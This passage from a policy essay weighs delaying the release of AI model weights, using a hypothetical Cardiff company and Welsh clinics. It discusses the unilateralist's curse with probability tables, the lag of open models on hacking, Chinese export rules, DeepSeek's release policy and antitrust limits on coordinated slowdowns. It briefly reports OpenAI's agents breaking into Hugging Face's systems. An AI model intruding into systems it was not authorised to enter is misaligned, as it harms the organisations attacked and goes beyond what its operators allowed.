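Israel's experience suggests that an office with a power to delay might not last. But Shoham, Israel's commissioner, could delay the bills of the politicians who were able to abolish his post, whereas a commissioner for AI releases would mainly delay companies, which can lobby a parliament but cannot vote in it. The AI commissioner's office would be in more danger if ministers had promised a large developer a quick launch in return for investment.

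A cautious legislature could begin by giving the office the right to notice, information and an answer. Developers would then have to accept roughly what Welsh public bodies already accept in a section 20 review. The legislature could add the power to delay once the office had shown that its objections were well founded. Until then, the company in Cardiff could still publish on 1 March, but it would first have to explain in public why the clinics could not have their two months.

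## What if a rival company or another country releases the same thing anyway?

If a rival releases an equivalent model, the careful company's restraint has achieved little beyond a delay. Suppose the company in Cardiff agrees to wait until May before publishing the weights of its flaw-finding model, and on 1 February a developer abroad publishes one that is just as good. The clinics are then exposed by a release that nobody in Britain had any say in.

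### The most optimistic developer decides

A rival may release the same thing even if every developer means well. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider a group whose members can each take a step alone and want to take it only if it does good overall. The group will take harmful steps too often, because the member who most overrates the step is the one who acts. The paper calls this the unilateralist's curse. In 1859 the Australian landowner Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two European rabbits, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same, and only one of them had to misjudge the harm for it to happen.

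In their model, the step has a true value that nobody knows. Each member estimates that value with a random error and goes ahead if the estimate is positive. If the step is harmful and each of N members independently has a chance p of wrongly expecting a benefit, the chance that at least one goes ahead is 1 − (1 − p)^N.

If five developers each independently have a 10 per cent chance of wrongly releasing a harmful model, the chance that all five hold back is 0.9^5, or 59 per cent. The chance that at least one releases it is therefore 41 per cent. If one developer then gets a review that never fails, the chance of release falls only to 1 − 0.9^4, about 34 per cent, because the other four are as fallible as before.

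| Arrangement for five developers | Chance that a harmful model gets out |
|---|---|
| Each decides alone | 41% |
| One has a perfect review | 34% |
| Three have perfect reviews | 19% |
| All five have a review that halves their errors | 23% |
| All five vote and obey the majority | 0.9% |

A mediocre review of every developer works much better than a perfect review of only one. The vote works best because it fails only if three developers make the same mistake at once.

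These figures assume the developers' errors are independent, but real developers read the same research, hire each other's staff and use some of the same evaluators. If all five relied on one test that misses the danger 10 per cent of the time, the chance of a harmful release would be 10 per cent. A vote would not lower it, because all five would make the same mistake. A perfect review of one developer would lower it only if that developer told the others what the review found. If half of each developer's 10 per cent chance of error came from a shared fault, the chance of a harmful release would be about 27.5 per cent.

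Commercial pressure also makes every developer more likely to err toward release. If the wish to launch raised each developer's error rate from 10 to 20 per cent, the chance that at least one of them would make a harmful release would be 67 per cent, again assuming that their errors are independent.

### Talking, discounting and deferring

One of the three remedies that Bostrom and colleagues propose is for the members to share their evidence and reasoning, though this is sometimes impossible because the evidence is itself dangerous. Another is for each member to discount its own optimism, as a sensible bidder at an auction does, by asking what the step is probably worth if everyone else has judged it harmful. In one version of the model, with four members, each should act only if its estimate is at least one standard deviation above zero. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post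 on the forum LessWrong, makes the related point that the curse doesn't affect all agents, since rational ones adjust for it. A developer can make this adjustment without talking to its rivals, but it needs a rough idea of how many there are.

The third remedy is to defer to a law, a custom or a vote, regardless of one's own judgment. American microbiologists did something like this in 1974, when they suspended recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety together. The pause held until their conference at Asilomar the following February. But deferring to national law does not work between countries, because the country with the most favorable view of a release will allow it.

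A vote also raises the question of who should take part. If only those able to release a model vote, the millions of people it affects have no say. A developer that intends to publish regardless of the result arguably should not vote.

Deferring to others can block good releases too. If all five developers had to agree, and each had an independent 10 per cent chance of wrongly objecting to a beneficial model, the group would block that model 41 per cent of the time. Each permanent member of the UN Security Council can block a resolution in this way. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history does not clearly favour conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers even though most of his colleagues with access to them presumably thought that doing so would do no good. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* uses that concession to argue that unilateral action is mostly beneficial.

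They reply that people may remember the mavericks who did damage less well than those who turned out to be right, and that a wider electorate might have backed Ellsberg. By the second reply's reasoning, an AI developer that disagrees with its rivals can appeal to the people its release would affect. Ellsberg's leak was as irreversible as publishing a model's weights, so irreversibility alone doesn't make it wrong to act unilaterally. The case for deferring to others is much stronger when a mistake could kill many people.

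### How far behind are the open models?

How much time a company gains by holding back a model depends on how closely rivals follow. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by Britain's AI Security Institute in July 2026, compared open-weight and closed models on hacking. The best open model it tested was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed like closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines, it got as far as a closed model almost seven months older. Open models released in the first nine months of 2025 had been six to ten months behind closed models.

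Other estimates are similar. *Open-weight models*, a page by the research group Epoch AI, puts the lag in hacking at six to seven months in October 2026, with Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 the leading open model. From January to May, Epoch AI found an average lag of four months across all abilities. In April, CAISI put DeepSeek's V4 Pro about eight months behind. These groups used different tests, so the figures don't show a trend.

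The gap also changes as new models come out. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, released Kimi K3.1 Pro as a hosted model in October and promised to publish the weights by 4 November. The model scored 55 on an index of general ability when the best closed model scored 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). By 4 December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026).

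Attackers do not need the best model to do damage. Software makers often publish the code for a fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported on 29 October that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for Firefox into working attacks for about $1,000 each. Part of what the clinics fear from the company in Cardiff can already be downloaded.

Open-weight models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, thinks a system that stops one attack can fend off millions more. In the same article, Papadatos calls this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can adapt. The clinics are more like the hospital in this respect, since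 their booking software is ten years old.

### What China requires before a release

China had compulsory reviews before the United States had voluntary ones, although people who say that China will publish such models anyway often assume that nobody there checks them. *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington* (Carvao, 2026) describes 2023 rules that require generative AI services that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to undergo a security assessment and file details with the Cyberspace Administration. The system is closely tied to censorship. It also covers services to the public inside China, so it gives little protection to a clinic in Wales that someone attacks with downloaded weights.

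On 16 October 2026, two Chinese ministries proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the country's list of banned and restricted exports. The official notice, *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (Ministry of Commerce, 2026), invited comments until 15 November and required exporters to register transfers of these technologies immediately, before the list is final.

Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report the Chinese commerce ministry's explanation of its draft changes to the country's technology export controls. The draft would ban exports of AI technology that generates malicious code and restrict exports of AI technology that helps find software vulnerabilities. But releasing AI technology as open source would qualify for an automatic licence, granted more or less on application, and technology already in the public domain would be exempt. Foreigners could also keep using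 restricted models through apps and online interfaces. So if a model that finds vulnerabilities counted as restricted technology, its Chinese developer could probably still publish the weights after applying for the automatic licence. The government would at least know of the release, and could later make the licence harder to get.

A rival company or another country may still do so. The Straits Times reported in July that Chinese officials had discussed export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models*, 2026). In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) argues that China's leaders want both openness and control and have not decided how to balance them. By 22 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to a state-media account cited in *China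 won't stop its AI from going global* (2026).

DeepSeek has also adopted its own procedure. *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026) describes a policy of 3 December that requires separate approval to publish the weights of a model already cleared for hosted use. Staff first test the model without the filters that run on DeepSeek's servers. They then compare it with the best open and closed models on cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, manipulation and loss of control.

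At DeepSeek, a model weaker than the best open one in an area goes through standard procedures. A model that equals or beats the best open one needs safeguards and the consent of an ethics committee with at least seven members. If a model matches the leading closed ones, DeepSeek also has to show that it stays below certain red lines by a margin of safety. The company relies on expert judgement to show this and has not promised to publish the full analysis. DeepSeek still makes the release decision, but on paper its procedure for publishing weights is stricter than those of several American developers that signed the White House accord.

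### Can one country decide for people abroad?

The people abroad who lost access to Claude Fable 5 in June had no vote in the United States, and no official there was responsible for hearing from them. A developer in China likewise has no obligation to hear from the clinics in Wales, and the British government could not require it to.

Ten members, including the United States, Britain, Japan, Kenya and the European Union but not China, set up an International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024. They compare testing methods and run joint exercises, but the network gave none of them authority over releases. At a summit in Seoul earlier that year, 16 companies, including Zhipu AI (now Z.ai), promised not to deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below thresholds they would set themselves. At the next summit, in Paris in February 2025, about 60 countries, including China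 but not the United States or Britain, signed a declaration on AI that put no limits on releases.

Cooperation on a single model has gone further. Moonshot released Kimi K3 as a hosted model on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by the 27th. Between those dates, UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, tested it together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it significantly less capable at hacking than the newest frontier models. The institutes could not have stopped a company in Beijing from publishing the weights, but a finding of strong hacking ability would have given hospitals in both countries several days' warning and Moonshot a reason to wait.

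That procedure could be extended to other countries without a world regulator. A developer planning to publish weights could notify the institutes of several countries, each institute could report how the release would affect its own people, and the developer's home authority would have to respond to those reports before deciding. This would give foreigners some influence, which is what the all-affected principle most plausibly requires here. Giving every country a veto would be a mistake for the same reason as requiring all five developers to agree.

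### May competitors agree to wait?

If no government will coordinate developers, they might coordinate themselves, but American antitrust law makes that risky. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports on a suit that four paying subscribers to AI services filed in California on 18 September, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class. Six days earlier, Amodei had published an essay urging the industry to slow down together, and Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day. The subscribers call this an illegal agreement that makes their subscriptions worth less, but they do not object to a company slowing down on its own.

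An antitrust plaintiff still has to prove an agreement. Rivals who make similar public statements have not necessarily made one, and nobody has shown that any of the four companies slowed down because the others promised to. If there was an agreement, good motives may not make it legal. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineers' society that had banned competitive bidding on the grounds that cheap engineering was dangerous. The court refused to accept that competition itself was the danger.

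Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government for a narrow waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Each view has a precedent. In 2014 federal antitrust officials announced that companies could usually share information about cyber threats without breaking the law. But official guidance does not stop customers from suing, and the next year Congress exempted that kind of sharing.

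A similar exemption for AI could cover test results, security incidents and warnings about particular abilities, which is most of what the first remedy for the unilateralist's curse needs. But a joint decision on when to release models should need the approval of a public body that has heard from the people who would go without the models. Four chief executives who agree on a date have no more authority over the public than one, and they would gain if the agreement also held back a smaller competitor. Companies can already ask for a law together, since American courts protect joint lobbying. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) notes that the subscribers do not oppose such requests.

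### "Someone else will do it"

A developer under pressure to publish can still say that holding back is pointless because someone else will release the same thing. Sometimes this is true, as it was after others replicated GPT-2. But the claim is a forecast, so it needs a date and a probability before anyone can act on it.

Suppose the company in Cardiff could publish on 1 March or wait two months while the clinics make their repairs. If it publishes at once, attacks cost the clinics $300 million. If there is a 20 per cent chance that a rival publishes an equally good model during the wait, waiting leaves an expected loss of at most $60 million. It therefore saves at least $240 million, even though the company cannot control the rival. At a 90 per cent chance, waiting saves only about $30 million, and the benefits of early publication might be worth more. Open models are six or seven months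 behind on hacking, so the lower probability is more realistic for a frontier model. Most rivals would not catch up during a two-month wait, but they probably would during a two-year one.

A forecast that a rival will release the same thing can also help cause that release. If five developers each publish because they are sure one of the others will, all five publish, and each can later claim that its forecast was correct.

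Policymakers use a milder version of the claim when they judge a release by its "marginal" risk, which the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) defines as the risk it adds or removes compared with existing alternatives. This measure is sensible for a single release but works badly as the only rule for a series of them. Under DeepSeek's policy, a model weaker than the best open one gets the lightest review. If another developer carelessly publishes a dangerous model, slightly weaker dangerous models then qualify for that review. A fixed limit on the capabilities of any published model, regardless of what others have published, would prevent this.

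Whether a company is responsible for a release is a separate question from whether its decision changes the outcome. In 1973 the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who is offered a job developing chemical weapons. If George refuses, a keener man will take the job and do the work faster. Williams thought that a person's own part in such work matters, and that adding up the consequences leaves this out. Courts take a similar view of some physical harms. If two people carelessly start separate fires that merge and burn down a house, each can be liable, even though either fire alone would have destroyed it.

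The excuse is also stronger in George's case than in an AI release. There is only one job, so by taking it he would keep the more eager man out. Publishing a model's weights doesn't stop a careless rival from publishing its own model the following week, and attackers can then choose between the two. "Better us than them" makes more sense for a hosted service that wins customers away from a worse one.

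A review board should hear the forecast that a rival will release the same thing, because people have good reason to accept a release if an independent body has found that waiting would protect almost nobody. But the company gains from publishing, so it should not be the only judge of what its rivals will do. In Cardiff, the company could give the board its evidence about the developer abroad in January, and the clinics' association could dispute that evidence. If the board still ordered a two-month wait, it could let the company ask for an earlier date if the rival published first.
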